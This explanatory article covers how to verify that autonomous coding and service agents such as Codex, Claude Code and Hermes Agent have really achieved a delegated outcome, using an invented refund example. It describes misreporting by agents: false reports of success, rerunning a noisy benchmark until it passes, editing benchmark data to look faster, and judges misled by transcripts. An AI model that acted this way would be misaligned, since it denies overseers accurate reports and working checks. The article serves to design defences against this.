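# How to verify that an autonomous agent has achieved the requested outcome

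## Background: the difference between working, reporting success and succeeding

An autonomous agent is a language model that uses software tools to work on a task in repeated steps, without a person approving each one. People use agents to change code, answer support tickets, book travel and move money, and one run can last hours or days. Verifying that an agent has achieved the requested outcome means establishing that the result the person asked for now exists and that whatever had to stay the same did. The agent's own message that it has finished does not establish this.

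### One task, from request to final message

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. Before the model receives the request, the harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a message about which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.

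A language model can only produce text, which the harness treats either as a message for the user or as a request to run a tool. In Bolin's example, the model requests a command that prints README.md. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can then request an edit, receive the result, request something else, and continue this way for hundreds of steps. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, in this case one saying that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture. The harness displays the message and waits for the user, who replies that the diagram is not bad but lacks the bike shed. A new round then begins, with the whole history of the previous one in its prompt.

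People often use "agent" to mean the model and the harness together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together. A session is one continuing line of work with its own history, which a user can pause and resume (called a thread in Codex). The transcript is the record of that session, including the messages, tool calls and results.

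Harnesses usually save this record, but it is easy to overestimate what it includes. Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, warns that a session saves the conversation but not the files. If a developer copies a session to try a different approach, both copies still use the same files, so an edit made from one affects the other. An agent that resumes a session on Monday therefore has an exact record of what a file contained on Friday, but someone may have changed the file over the weekend.

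Much confusion starts with the rule for when an agent stops. Bolin describes the final message as the signal that the loop has terminated, and the work as complete "from the agent's perspective". That message might be a question to the user. The model may have run tests before it stopped, but the loop would have ended in the same way if it had run none. In Anthropic's toolkit, each run ends with a result record whose subtype can read "success" or name an error, such as reaching the limit on turns or spending. Judging by those alternatives, "success" describes how the run ended, not whether the agent achieved the task.

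### An invented example

The following request is invented. A worker at an online shop gives it to an agent:

> Refund order 4417 (80 euros) to the card it was paid with, leave the customer's other order alone, and tell me when it is done.

Suppose the customer bought the same jacket in two sizes, placing a separate 80-euro order for each and paying with a different card each time. She returned the jacket from order 4417 and kept the one from order 4471. The agent can search the shop's order database, call the payment provider's refund service and write notes on the customer's record.

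The requested outcome is a state of the world in which 80 euros have been refunded, exactly once, to the card that paid for order 4417, and order 4471 is unchanged. The worker also asked for a message about the outcome. The message is not part of the outcome, but it is the only requested item the worker can observe without looking anything up. The agent can send this message while the money is still in the shop's account.

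### Four statements about a run

Four different statements can be true of the agent's work on this refund:

1. The agent is still working on the task.
2. Its plan, notes and actions agree with one another.
3. It reports success.
4. The requested outcome holds.

People slide from one to the next without noticing. It takes only small accidents to pull them apart.

An agent can keep working without getting closer to the requested outcome. For example, if the refund service rejects its credentials, the agent may try again, look for another route, write a progress note and try again. After two hours, the transcript contains many attempts, but no money has reached the customer's card. Memory, resumed sessions and corrections from the worker could extend this run by days without producing a refund. Activity is evidence that the loop has not ended, and the loop continues as long as the model keeps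 requesting tool calls and the harness allows them.

An agent's plan, notes and actions can all agree and still be wrong, although their agreement is more persuasive because a careful reviewer would look for it in a transcript. Suppose the agent swaps two digits of the order number at the start and writes 4471 into its plan. It looks up order 4471 and finds a jacket for 80 euros, as expected. It refunds that order to the card that paid for it, records the refund under 4471, rereads its notes and finds everything in order. The plan, notes and actions agree because they are all based on the same misreading. The agent's target, meaning the state of the world it is working toward, was wrong from the second minute, and the agent has now done what the worker told it to avoid. Better notes would not have helped, because they would have contained the same wrong order number.

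An agent's report of success can be wrong even when the agent has the right order and some evidence for its claim. The refund service returns "accepted", which means that the request is in a queue. The agent tells the worker that the 80 euros are back on the card. That night the bank rejects the payment because the customer has closed the account linked to the card. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent that ends its transcript with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also gives a web browsing example, in which a shop's confirmation page can appear even though no order was placed, so a sound test checks the shop's own records.

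Reports of this kind are older than language models. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, drew on term papers about real software projects. One described monthly status reports to a customer, in which a project at the 50 per cent mark tended to be reported as 90 per cent complete.

An agent can also achieve the requested outcome without reporting it. If its connection breaks just after the refund goes through, the agent stops working and reports nothing, but the customer has still been refunded. A worker who assumes the agent failed and restarts it may refund the customer twice. Activity, consistency and reports are still useful evidence because they show a reviewer where to look, but they don't establish whether the card was refunded.

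### Two speakers, two kinds of error

To decide whether the agent succeeded, we need a completion condition, which is a written statement of what must be true for the task to count as done. A completion check is any procedure that decides whether that condition holds. A state check is a completion check that reads the changed system itself, which in this example means the payment provider's records and the two orders. A judge is a language model used to decide whether the task was completed.

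The agent's report and the check's result can each be wrong about the refund. The table compares both with what happened.

| | The refund is on the right card and order 4471 is unchanged | The refund is missing or misdirected, or order 4471 has changed |
|---|---|---|
| **The verdict is "done"** | Agent: true report of success. Check: correct acceptance. | Agent: *false success*. Check: *false acceptance*. |
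| **The verdict is "not done"** | Agent: mistaken report of failure. Check: *false rejection*. | Agent: *honest failure*. Check: correct rejection. |

A false success is a run in which the agent says the task is done when it is not. The term does not imply that the agent lied; the agents that misread the order number and misunderstood "accepted" both produced false successes. In an honest failure, the task is also not done, but the agent says so and may explain why, for example that the service rejected its credentials. The customer is no better off at that moment, but an honest failure is much less harmful because the worker knows there is something left to do.

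False acceptance and false rejection are errors of the check, which either passes work that is wrong or fails work that is right. A check based only on the agent's final message accepts every false success. Checking the state of the system is better, but the result depends on which details are checked. In an illustrative refund task, Anthropic expects a ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund with the status "processed". The agent must also verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns, and a language model assesses tone and clarity. The run that refunded order 4471 could meet all these requirements because none of them specifies the order, so a check can use the right database and still miss the mistake. Anthropic offers the task to show the range of possible checks, and a shop that adopted it would presumably add the order number.

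False rejections tend to have more mundane causes. For example, a script that looks for "80.00" will fail a correct refund if the payment provider writes "80,00 EUR". This causes harm if someone sees the failed check and issues the refund again.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguished verification from validation long before agents existed. NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, says verification proves that "the product was done right" and validation that "the right product was done". Verification produces evidence for each written requirement that says what the product "shall" do. Validation checks with customers and users whether the product does what they expected in the place where they will use it.

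*Verification (glossary)*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, reproduces an international standard's definition of verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that the specified requirements have been fulfilled. The payment provider's record of a refund would qualify as such evidence, while an agent's assurance that it issued the refund hardly would.

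In a presentation to a systems engineering symposium, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) distinguish validating the requirements from validating the product. Validating the requirements means checking that they properly represent what the customer needs, while validating the product means checking that the finished product meets that need when typical operators use it in a typical setting. For work that a person delegates to an agent, validating the requirements matters most, because the specification can be checked against what the person wants before any money is spent.

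Work can pass verification and fail validation. NASA discusses such systems and says the remedy starts early in a project, with a clear account of how people will operate the system and frequent conversation with them. Boehm describes a team that built a business order-processing system by an exemplary step-by-step method, deriving each part from the one above it, but spent too little effort defining what belonged at the top. The finished system was more error-prone and frustrating than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced. Boehm concluded that engineers who turn an arbitrary specification into a correct program have not met their full responsibility.

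In the refund example, suppose the worker's completion condition reads "a refund of 80 euros exists for order 4417", and the agent issues store credit. Verification succeeds because the refund exists. The condition omits the original request's words about the card, and comparing the two would reveal the omission. The problem is harder to detect when the request itself is wrong. Suppose the customer had phoned that morning to say that she had closed the account behind the card and wanted a bank transfer. The agent could then follow the worker's request exactly, and comparing documents would not reveal the problem unless someone had made a note of the call.

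Failing verification does not prove that the result was bad. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, found a better solution for the user. The airline might have disagreed. Settling that question is part of validation, because the answer depends on whose purpose the specification was meant to express.

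The word "verify" in *How to verify that an autonomous agent has achieved the requested outcome* covers both verification and validation. Verifying the refund requires a correct condition for success and a check that the condition holds, without relying on the agent's word.

### The order of the work

Verification in this broad sense starts before the agent begins work. The person who delegates the refund should first know what keeps the agent going and what makes it stop, because that determines how much they can conclude from its final message. The next step is to state the completion condition in terms that somebody can check, and the worker confirms it with whoever wants the result. Once the agent stops, a state check compares the payment records and both orders with the condition, and a judge may assess anything that can't be settled from the records.

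The reviewer then compares the agent's target with the original request to catch mistakes like the swapped digits, which checking the agent's own notes would only confirm. After a long run, the reviewer also looks for instructions that were lost when the harness summarised the session or stored part of it in memory. If the agent attempted the same check several times, the reviewer needs to know how many, because each attempt gives bad work another chance to pass an imperfect check. The worker can close the ticket after these checks.

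## How persistent agents keep working, and how they decide to stop

The message that ends an agent's loop may come ten minutes into a job that needs two days. Software makers have therefore built ways to continue the work after that message. The agent can store notes for later, a user can reopen an old session, the harness can start new turns automatically, and a person can send corrections while the agent is working. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a prompt and writing its next closing message.) These are all forms of persistence. Each serves a different purpose, and all of them can work perfectly while the customer's 80 euros are still missing.

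### Stored memory

Memory is text that lasts beyond the session in which it was written. Vaughan (2026) describes two forms in Codex. Memories in the user's settings apply to every thread and hold preferences, project conventions and recurring instructions, which the user can read and edit. A project can also have its own memory files, which the agent reads when a thread starts.

Other systems store facts about the task itself. The *Goal* workflow from GitHub Next, a research group at GitHub, keeps a file that lists the last run, the current checkpoint, lessons, blockers and the history of earlier runs. A new run can then continue from where the previous one stopped.

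Memory should give an agent what it needs to know from earlier work, but a note can be false even if the software saves and loads it correctly. For example, an agent might have correctly noted last year which card a shop's customer uses, but she has since paid for order 4417 with another card. If the agent trusts the note instead of looking up the order, it will send the refund to the wrong card. Memory also leaves things out, which causes separate problems in long runs.

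### Resumed sessions

Resuming a session restores its conversation, which shows where the work stopped. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, a user resumes a thread by sending it another prompt. In the meantime, processes may have died and files may have changed. Anthropic warns that resuming a session in Claude Code, its coding agent, does not restart background commands that were running when the session ended. The last entry in the transcript might show a script watching for the bank's answer, even though that script stopped running on Friday.

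Some products restore the goal as well as the conversation when a user resumes a session. Claude Code restores a goal that was still active when the session ended, but resets the turn count, timer and spending record. Before version 2.1.239, one way of reopening sessions failed to restore the goal. According to *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex versions since 0.133.0 keep a paused goal paused when the user resumes the session, until the user explicitly restarts it.

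An agent can restore its saved goal exactly and still have the wrong goal, because the request may have changed while the agent was paused. If the customer phoned over the weekend to ask for a bank transfer instead, the agent will still resume on Monday with Friday's instruction.

### Automatic continuation

Continuation starts a new turn when no person has asked for one. The simplest trigger is a timer. In Claude Code, the command `/loop` stores a prompt and reruns it at an interval the user chooses. If the user gives no interval, the model picks a delay between one minute and one hour after each round.

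A timer determines when the agent checks again. An agent told to check the refund every half hour could read "accepted" more than 300 times before the loop expired after seven days. A model that sets its own pace can cancel the next round once it considers the task complete. Since 6 November 2026, the loop also ends if a turn finishes without scheduling another. Before that change, Anthropic's software scheduled a fallback round in such cases. When such a loop stops now, the model may have finished the job, or it may have omitted the tool call that schedules the next round.

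A harness can also continue the agent's work as soon as a turn ends. It stores a goal with the session and, whenever the agent stops, determines whether to start another turn. This requires a stopping rule, so products that work this way usually include a completion check.

Keeping an agent working is separate from giving it permission to act, though people sometimes confuse the two. Claude Code's auto mode approves tool calls within a turn but doesn't start new turns, while a goal starts new turns without approving any tool calls. If someone sets a goal in the evening and leaves the permissions at their strictest, the agent may spend the night waiting for approval to run one command.

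### Steering

Steering means correcting or redirecting an agent while it is working. The user's message enters the session history, and the agent reads it before its next step or turn. OpenAI suggests using such messages to adjust constraints, such as requiring a particular software library, and offers a side chat for people who only want a status report. Codex and Nous Research's Hermes Agent both handle a waiting user message before continuing automatically.

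Steering lets a person change what an agent should do next, but it can't undo what the agent has already done. In early November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that messages reach a busy background agent sooner. Claude Code now moves the agent's current command into the background and delivers the message while the command keeps running. If that command is the refund, the payment can still go out while the agent reads "wrong order, stop".

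A user's correction can also reach the agent but not the judge that checks its work. In Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, the judge receives the text of the goal, the end of the agent's latest response and a list of background processes, but not the user's ordinary messages. Suppose the worker's goal says to refund the card, and halfway through the worker tells the agent that the customer now wants a bank transfer. The agent makes the transfer and reports it. The judge compares that report with the original goal and may well send the agent back to refund the card too.

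Nous Research provides a separate command, `/subgoal`, which adds a criterion to both the agent's instructions and the judge's. It doesn't replace the original objective, so the worker in this example should set a new goal. GitHub Next instead lets people comment on the page that describes the task, and the next run treats their comments as part of the terms.

### Claude Code: a second model reads the conversation

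In spring 2026, several products gained a command called `/goal`. Willison (2026) reported in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that Codex had added it on 30 April, and called it OpenAI's version of the "Ralph loop", developers' nickname for running an agent repeatedly on one objective. Claude Code added its version in the week of 11–15 May (Anthropic, *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI declared its feature ready for general use on 21 May (gihyo.jp, 2026). The products differ greatly in who decides that the work is done.

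In Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the user types the command followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters. The condition doubles as the first instruction, and the agent starts work on it at once. When the agent finishes a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model. By default this is a small, fast one, from the Haiku line if the session runs on Anthropic's own service. It returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

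- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the agent receives the reason as guidance.
- "Met" clears the goal, and Claude Code records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" also clears the goal, and Claude Code records it as failed.

The second model calls no tools. Anthropic says this model can judge only what the working agent has already brought into the conversation, and advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. "All tests pass" works because the agent runs the tests and the results appear in the transcript.

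The refund is harder to judge. If the agent swapped two digits and worked on order 4471, the second model has a fair chance of noticing, because the worker's condition names order 4417 and the transcript is full of lookups for 4471. If the agent had the right order but mistook "accepted" for "paid", the second model cannot ask the payment provider what happened overnight. It has to decide from the word "accepted" and the agent's confident message to the worker. How well models decide such cases has to be measured, but it follows from the design that no evaluator of this kind can catch an error that left no trace in the conversation.

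How well this arrangement works also depends on who wrote the condition. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.227* (2026), since August the working model has been able to propose a condition for the user to accept, or to set one directly if the user has already stated the outcome. But if the model misreads 4417 while writing the condition, the second model will compare the work with the wrong number and find that everything matches.

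Several things besides a verdict can end or interrupt the loop. Claude Code clears the goal after an error that only the user can fix, such as a failed login or an exhausted credit balance. In interactive sessions from version 2.1.269 on, it retries up to three times after a temporary fault such as a dropped connection, and pauses when retrying would not help, such as at a usage limit. If the agent answers the evaluator for several turns without using a tool, Claude Code returns control to the user and keeps the goal in place. It also postpones the verdict while background work is running, since the result might change the verdict.

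Claude Code's goal has no built-in turn limit, but a user can add one to the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns". The second model judges this clause from the conversation, as it does the rest of the condition. Because only three verdicts are available, a run that reaches its twentieth turn without completing the task presumably counts as "met", and the transcript entry would read "achieved". The user would then need to read the reason as well as the verdict to tell whether the task was completed.

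### Codex: the working model audits itself

Codex lets the model that did the work decide when to stop. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a Goal as a stored record, attached to one thread, that contains the objective, its status, a budget and an account of progress. The Goal does not carry over to other threads, because the files the agent read and the commands it ran belong to the original thread.

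After a turn ends, Codex checks that the Goal is active and within budget, that no other work is pending and that no user message is waiting. If so, it starts a continuation turn with a prompt that repeats the objective and requires an audit before completion. The model must compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. It keeps working unless it finds the objective met, in which case it calls a tool that marks the Goal complete. If the model makes no tool calls during a continuation turn, Codex suppresses the next automatic one, which keeps the agent from generating text indefinitely without acting.

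OpenAI illustrates the audit with a web shop's checkout that should respond to 95 per cent of requests in under 120 milliseconds, with all correctness tests still passing. Cutting the response time from 180 to 135 milliseconds does not complete the Goal, and neither does a faster checkout that fails its tests. If the agent can't run the benchmark, it has to report the obstacle.

These rules are sensible, but they are instructions to the model. The harness lets the model mark a Goal complete and reserves pausing and clearing for the user. In OpenAI's account, however, no other component checks whether the model read the benchmark results correctly. Elsewhere OpenAI tells users that Codex stops when it is "confident" it has reached the stopping condition. Vaughan likewise describes the status "achieved" as the agent's own assessment. The model is instructed to look at the evidence, but it makes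 the decision itself, so OpenAI's slogan that the evidence decides is imprecise.

The working model has a large advantage over Claude Code's evaluator because it can use tools. If its audit includes a query to the payment provider, it can discover that the bank rejected the refund. But the audit can also repeat the model's earlier mistakes. The agent that swapped the digits would query the provider about order 4471 and find an 80-euro refund. Codex keeps the original objective in view, which gives the agent another chance to notice that the order numbers differ, but it has already missed this once.

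OpenAI says that when the budget runs out, the agent should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and obstacles, and name the next useful step. Codex then records the Goal as limited by its budget. Because an idle Codex thread may have run out of budget, a person needs to check its status before concluding that the Goal was achieved.

Codex also has a "blocked" status for when it is stuck. OpenAI's guide doesn't list this among the states of a Goal, but Shi, working from the source code, includes "blocked" and "usage-limited" alongside the others. According to the tool description reproduced on CSDN, a Chinese developer site, the model may declare itself blocked only after the same obstacle has recurred in at least three consecutive turns and the model has reached an impasse. Work that is merely hard, slow or uncertain doesn't qualify. Under the same description, the model must not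 mark a Goal complete merely because the budget is running low.

These accounts probably differ because they were written at different times. OpenAI introduced Goals in version 0.128.0, and Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists version 0.169.1 by 18 November 2026. Anyone who builds a process on these statuses should check them in the installed version.

### Hermes Agent and GitHub Next's workflow

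Nous Research credits Codex for the idea behind `/goal` in its Hermes Agent, but adds a judge. After every turn, Hermes Agent sends the judge, which is a model, the goal and roughly the last four kilobytes of the agent's final response. The judge returns "done", "blocked", "continue" or "wait". "Blocked" pauses the goal with an explanation. "Wait" is for slow outside processes, such as a long test run. It suspends the loop until the process finishes, for at most 30 minutes, so that the agent doesn't keep checking on it.

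This judge gets less information than the one in Claude Code because it receives the agent's response but not the record of tool calls behind it. Nous Research calls it conservative because it accepts a goal only when the response explicitly confirms completion or clearly contains the finished product. This guards against an agent that drifts from the task before finishing it, but offers little protection against a false success, where the agent also confirms completion. If the agent reports that it has refunded 80 euros to the customer's card, the judge can't check the claim against an order number, the provider's record or an "accepted" status unless the agent's response includes them.

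Users can make the judge stricter by stating how the agent must prove the outcome. The judge then looks for concrete evidence, such as test output, but it still looks for that evidence in the agent's response. By default, the judge is the same model as the agent, called separately and without the session's history, but users can choose a different model.

For a firmer check, Hermes Agent has quality gates. A gate is a shell command, typically a test suite, that must finish without an error before the judge evaluates the work. If it fails, Hermes Agent skips the judge and gives the agent the end of the error output. A gate runs again each time instead of reusing an old result. By default the agent has three retries per gate, after which the goal pauses for a person to resolve the problem. A gate could query the payment provider, so it can perform a state check.

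The rest of the design also favours continuing. If the judge fails, for instance because the connection drops, the software treats the missing verdict as "continue". Nous Research relies on the turn budget, 20 turns by default, to limit the waste from this and from cases where the judge wrongly marks finished work as incomplete. For a program that renames photos, the worst outcome is some lost time, but an agent that has already paid a refund and is told to continue has up to 19 more chances to pay it again.

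GitHub Next's workflow spreads the work over separate scheduled runs. A person opens an issue, a page for describing and discussing a task, and writes down the outcome, the evidence that would prove it, the limits, and when the agent should give up and ask. Each run picks one active issue, reads any new comments, and advances the work on a single branch, a line of changes kept apart from the main code. It then posts a progress comment. When concrete evidence satisfies the written terms, the workflow posts the evidence and changes the issue's label to "goal-completed".

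GitHub Next describes no separate judge, so the agent that did the work apparently also decides when it is done. But it leaves its result in a draft pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. If the agent wrongly decides that it is done, a label changes, but a person can still review the proposal before accepting it. Refunds and bookings have no such review step unless someone builds one.

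### Scripted Stop hooks

Claude Code also lets users replace the model's verdict with their own program. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, and a Stop hook runs whenever the agent finishes responding. The `/goal` command is a Stop hook that uses a model. A script can instead run the tests, or query the payment provider for refunds on order 4417, and keep the agent from stopping until the check returns the expected result. Because the script checks the system directly, the agent's closing message can't affect the result.

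A Stop hook in Claude Code can let an agent stop while tests are failing if the hook returns the wrong exit code. By convention, a program exits with 0 for success and any other number for failure. Claude Code reserves exit code 2 for blocking. On most events, it treats other failures as a fault in the hook and lets the action go ahead. Test programs commonly exit with 1 when a test fails, so a user who installs the bare test command as a Stop hook may get an agent that stops despite failing tests. The same command works as intended as a gate in Hermes Agent. In Claude Code, the user can fix the problem with a short script that turns a failed test into exit code 2, or with a setting that makes any failure of the hook block.

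If a hook script keeps blocking the agent from stopping, Claude Code overrides it after eight blocks in a row with no tool call in between. An agent that keeps running tools between blocks therefore doesn't reach this limit, however little it achieves. Anthropic's best practices page gives the limit as eight consecutive blocks but doesn't mention tool calls, which makes the limit sound stricter than it is.

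Besides the script and the model that only reads, Anthropic offers a third kind of Stop hook, which it labels experimental. This hook starts a second agent with its own tools. The agent can read files and search code before returning a verdict, with up to 50 turns and a default limit of 60 seconds. For the refund, a fresh agent would start from the condition and look up order 4417 itself. Anthropic still recommends scripts for production work.

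### The checks side by side

The table shows Claude Code and Hermes Agent as of late November 2026. The entries for Codex and for GitHub Next's workflow are based on descriptions from June, but the Codex entry also includes the later "blocked" and "usage-limited" statuses.

| | Who decides | Evidence | Can the decider inspect the system? | What ends or pauses the loop besides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
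| Claude Code `/goal` | A second, usually smaller model | The condition and the conversation, including tool results | No | An "impossible" verdict, errors, usage limits, several turns without tool use, the user |
| Codex Goal | The working model | The thread and whatever the model looks up | Yes | The budget, usage limits, a recurring obstacle, the user |
| Hermes Agent `/goal` | A judge, by default the same model in a separate call | The goal, the end of the latest response, background processes | No, but a gate can do so first | A "blocked" verdict, 20 turns, a gate that keeps failing, the user |
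| GitHub Next's Goal | Apparently the working agent | The issue, its comments and test results on the branch | Yes | The stop condition written in the issue |
| Scripted Stop hook | The user's script | Whatever the script reads | Yes | Eight blocks without a tool call, an error in the script, the user |

In Codex, the working model can look at anything, but it judges its own work. Claude Code uses a separate evaluator that did none of the work and sees only what the worker shows it. Anthropic argues that a reviewer with fresh context is less biased. That seems right, though a misleading transcript can still mislead such a reviewer. Scripts avoid both problems, but somebody has to know in advance what to look for.

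### Persistent goals in the theory of intention

Researchers worked out what it means to keep pursuing a goal long before anyone sold a product that did so. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, wanted a formal account of the difference between intending something and merely wishing for it. Their answer rests on a notion they called a persistent goal. An agent $x$ has a persistent goal that $p$ be true when

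$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(x,p) \;=\;\; & \text{GOAL}(x,\ \text{LATER}\ p)\ \wedge\ \text{BEL}(x,\ \neg p)\ \wedge \\
& \text{BEFORE}\big(\,\text{BEL}(x,p)\ \vee\ \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\ \ \neg\,\text{GOAL}(x,\ \text{LATER}\ p)\,\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first part means that the agent wants $p$, which is false now, to become true later. The second means that the agent believes $p$ is false now. The third is the commitment that the agent will not drop the goal until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true (the box means "always from now on"). In the refund example, the agent wants the money to be on the card, believes that it isn't there yet, and will not give up until it believes that the money has arrived or never will.

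The definition does not require these beliefs to be correct, so Cohen and Levesque add correctness as a premise in their theorem about success. They assume that no agent keeps a goal forever, so the agent eventually drops this one. By the definition, it must first have believed that $p$ was true or that $p$ was impossible. If we rule out the belief that $p$ is impossible, the agent must have believed that $p$ was true. To conclude that $p$ actually was true, they need the premise they call competence, which is that the agent believes $p$ only when $p$ is the case. Without it, the argument proves only that the agent will eventually believe it has succeeded.

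We can use this result without settling whether language models have beliefs, because the harness in the products above acts on a verdict or a status instead. Claude Code's "met" and "impossible" correspond closely to the two beliefs in the definition. A budget limit corresponds to neither, because it stops the agent without anyone having concluded that the goal was achieved or out of reach. That is a good reason for OpenAI to distinguish it from completion.

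Cohen and Levesque called an agent that can stop only in these two ways fanatical, and described another kind that may also drop the goal when it no longer believes in the reason for it. For example, if the customer says she would rather keep the store credit, the refund is still possible and unpaid, but she no longer wants it. Products mostly rely on a person to notice the change and clear the goal.

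In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), Rao and Georgeff (1991) classified agents by when they may drop an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it stops believing success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded or until the outcome is no longer one of its goals. A Stop hook that keeps an agent from stopping until the tests pass imposes something close to blind commitment, and the cap on repeated blocks exists because a test may never pass.

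Rao and Georgeff's single-minded rule is slightly looser than Cohen and Levesque's. Cohen and Levesque's agent must believe the goal is impossible before it may quit, while a single-minded agent may quit as soon as it stops believing the goal is possible, so doubt is enough. Codex follows the stricter rule when it refuses to accept uncertainty as a reason for declaring a Goal blocked. This keeps the agent from giving up too early, but an agent with a hopeless task will use more of its budget before finding out that the task is hopeless.

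In both accounts, the agent stops when it or its judge believes the work is done, so the reliability of that decision depends on how the belief was formed. If Claude Code's second model returns "met" because it saw the word "accepted", every part has worked as designed, and more memory or a longer session would not have changed the verdict. A condition that required the provider's record to show a settled payment would have changed it, because "accepted" would then have been evidence that the work was unfinished.

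## Stating the outcome so that it can be checked

The worker's refund request is one sentence long. It doesn't define when a refund counts as paid, what the agent should do if the bank refuses it, or how anyone would notice a wrong order number. A colleague would fill these gaps from experience or ask about them. An agent may do neither, so the worker should settle them before it starts, when a correction takes only a few words and no money is lost.

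### From request to condition

A person can turn most requests into a completion condition in six steps:

1. Identify the object by something the agent cannot reinterpret, such as an order number or a file path.
2. Describe the end state instead of the action. "Refund the order" is an action, while "the provider's record shows a settled refund" is a state that somebody can look up.
3. Name the evidence that would show this state, and where to find it.
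4. List what must not change.
5. Set limits on the tools, money, time and attempts the agent may use.
6. Decide when the agent should stop and report a blocker.

For the refund, these steps give something like this:

> The payment provider's record shows exactly one refund for order 4417 (jacket, size M). The amount is 80.00 EUR, the status is "settled", and the money went to the card used to pay for the order, ending in 2093. Order 4471 and its payment are the same as before the agent started. The customer has received no store credit or other payment. The agent may read the order database and send one refund request. If the order number, size and card do not all match, it asks before paying anything. If the provider rejects the refund, or the refund has not settled after five working days, it stops and reports the provider's reply.

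Most of the extra words help catch a particular mistake. The order number already determines the size and card digits, but repeating them helps expose a wrong order number, much like the check digits in a bank account number. An agent that swaps two digits of the order number will open order 4471, which has the same jacket and price but a different size and card. "Exactly one" catches a second refund after a broken connection, and "settled" excludes a payment that is still in a queue. The worker should find out what the provider means by "settled", since it could describe money that has left the shop but hasn't reached the customer. Somebody must also save a copy of order 4471 beforehand for comparison.

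Identifying the object deserves the most care. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch, and worded each one in 32 ways while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. A script compared the system before and after each run, checking it against a list of objects the agent should change and a list of everything it should leave alone. When the instruction identified a unique object, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of runs. With the vaguest references, this fell to 8.6 per cent, and they acted on a wrong object in 75.1 per cent of runs. Vagueness about the action did less damage. The models were small or older, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may well do better.

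Ji and colleagues also varied whether the instruction concerned an isolated system or a shared one, where a mistake would affect other people. Agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs on isolated systems and 64.0 per cent on shared ones. A worker therefore can't rely on obvious danger to make an agent hesitate, and has to state the limit in the condition or, better, set it in the agent's permissions.

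### How the published advice differs

OpenAI lists six parts of a strong Goal: the outcome, a "verification surface" (the test, report or other material that proves the outcome was achieved), constraints on what must not get worse, boundaries on which files and tools the agent may use, an iteration policy for choosing the next attempt, and a condition for stopping when blocked. Anthropic recommends one measurable end state, a stated way to check it and any constraints that matter, with an optional limit on turns or time. GitHub Next's version is shorter. Horton, in */goooooooal!*, asks for a coherent objective with an "observable stopping condition".

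Some of the difference comes from how the products evaluate a condition. With Anthropic's product, the result of the stated check has to appear in the conversation, while OpenAI's can also accept files or source material as evidence. To determine when the agent should give up, OpenAI asks the user to define a blocker in advance, while Anthropic relies on its evaluator to recognise that a condition can never be met. A refund that a bank has held up for two weeks is still possible, so a Claude Code user also needs to decide how long to wait.

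OpenAI's iteration policy describes how to reach the outcome, which may help the agent but isn't needed to check the result. Neither company treats the identity of the object as a separate item, perhaps because their examples come from software projects in which "the checkout benchmark" can only mean one thing. When a shop has two 80-euro orders from the same customer, the stated outcome has to specify which order is meant.

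### A threshold with noise around it

In OpenAI's checkout example, the target for latency (response time) was under 120 milliseconds for 95 per cent of requests, so a fall from 180 to 135 was progress but did not meet the target. Noise could not plausibly explain the remaining 15-millisecond gap, but a result of 118 would be much harder to judge because a benchmark measures only a sample of requests.

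Let $q$ be the true share of requests that take 120 milliseconds or longer. The target amounts to $q < 0.05$. If a benchmark sends $n$ independent requests, the number of slow ones, $K$, follows a binomial distribution:

$$
K \sim \text{Binomial}(n, q), \qquad \text{SD}(K) = \sqrt{n\,q\,(1-q)}
$$

With 1,000 requests and $q$ exactly at 0.05, we expect 50 slow requests, give or take about 7, so a checkout at the limit will pass about half the time. To let it through less than one time in twenty, the condition must allow no more than 38 slow requests. But a checkout with a true slow rate of 4 per cent, which meets the target, will then fail more often than it passes. A longer benchmark reduces both errors. With 10,000 requests, the condition can allow 463 slow ones, and the 4 per cent checkout will pass almost every time.

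Requests in one run aren't independent, because a quiet hour on the machine speeds them all up. A better clause would require five runs of 2,000 requests on the same machine at different times, with no more than 463 slow requests in total. The condition must fix the number of runs and count all five, because otherwise the agent can keep rerunning the benchmark until it passes by chance. OpenAI advises users to state how to handle a flaky benchmark, but leaves the choice of rule to them.

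OpenAI's fuller version of this Goal limits the agent to using the checkout service, the benchmark fixtures (the prepared data the benchmark runs on) and related tests. An agent could read "use" as permission to edit all three, and reducing the benchmark data might make the checkout look faster. The condition should let the agent read the benchmark and the tests but not change them.

### A list that may be too short

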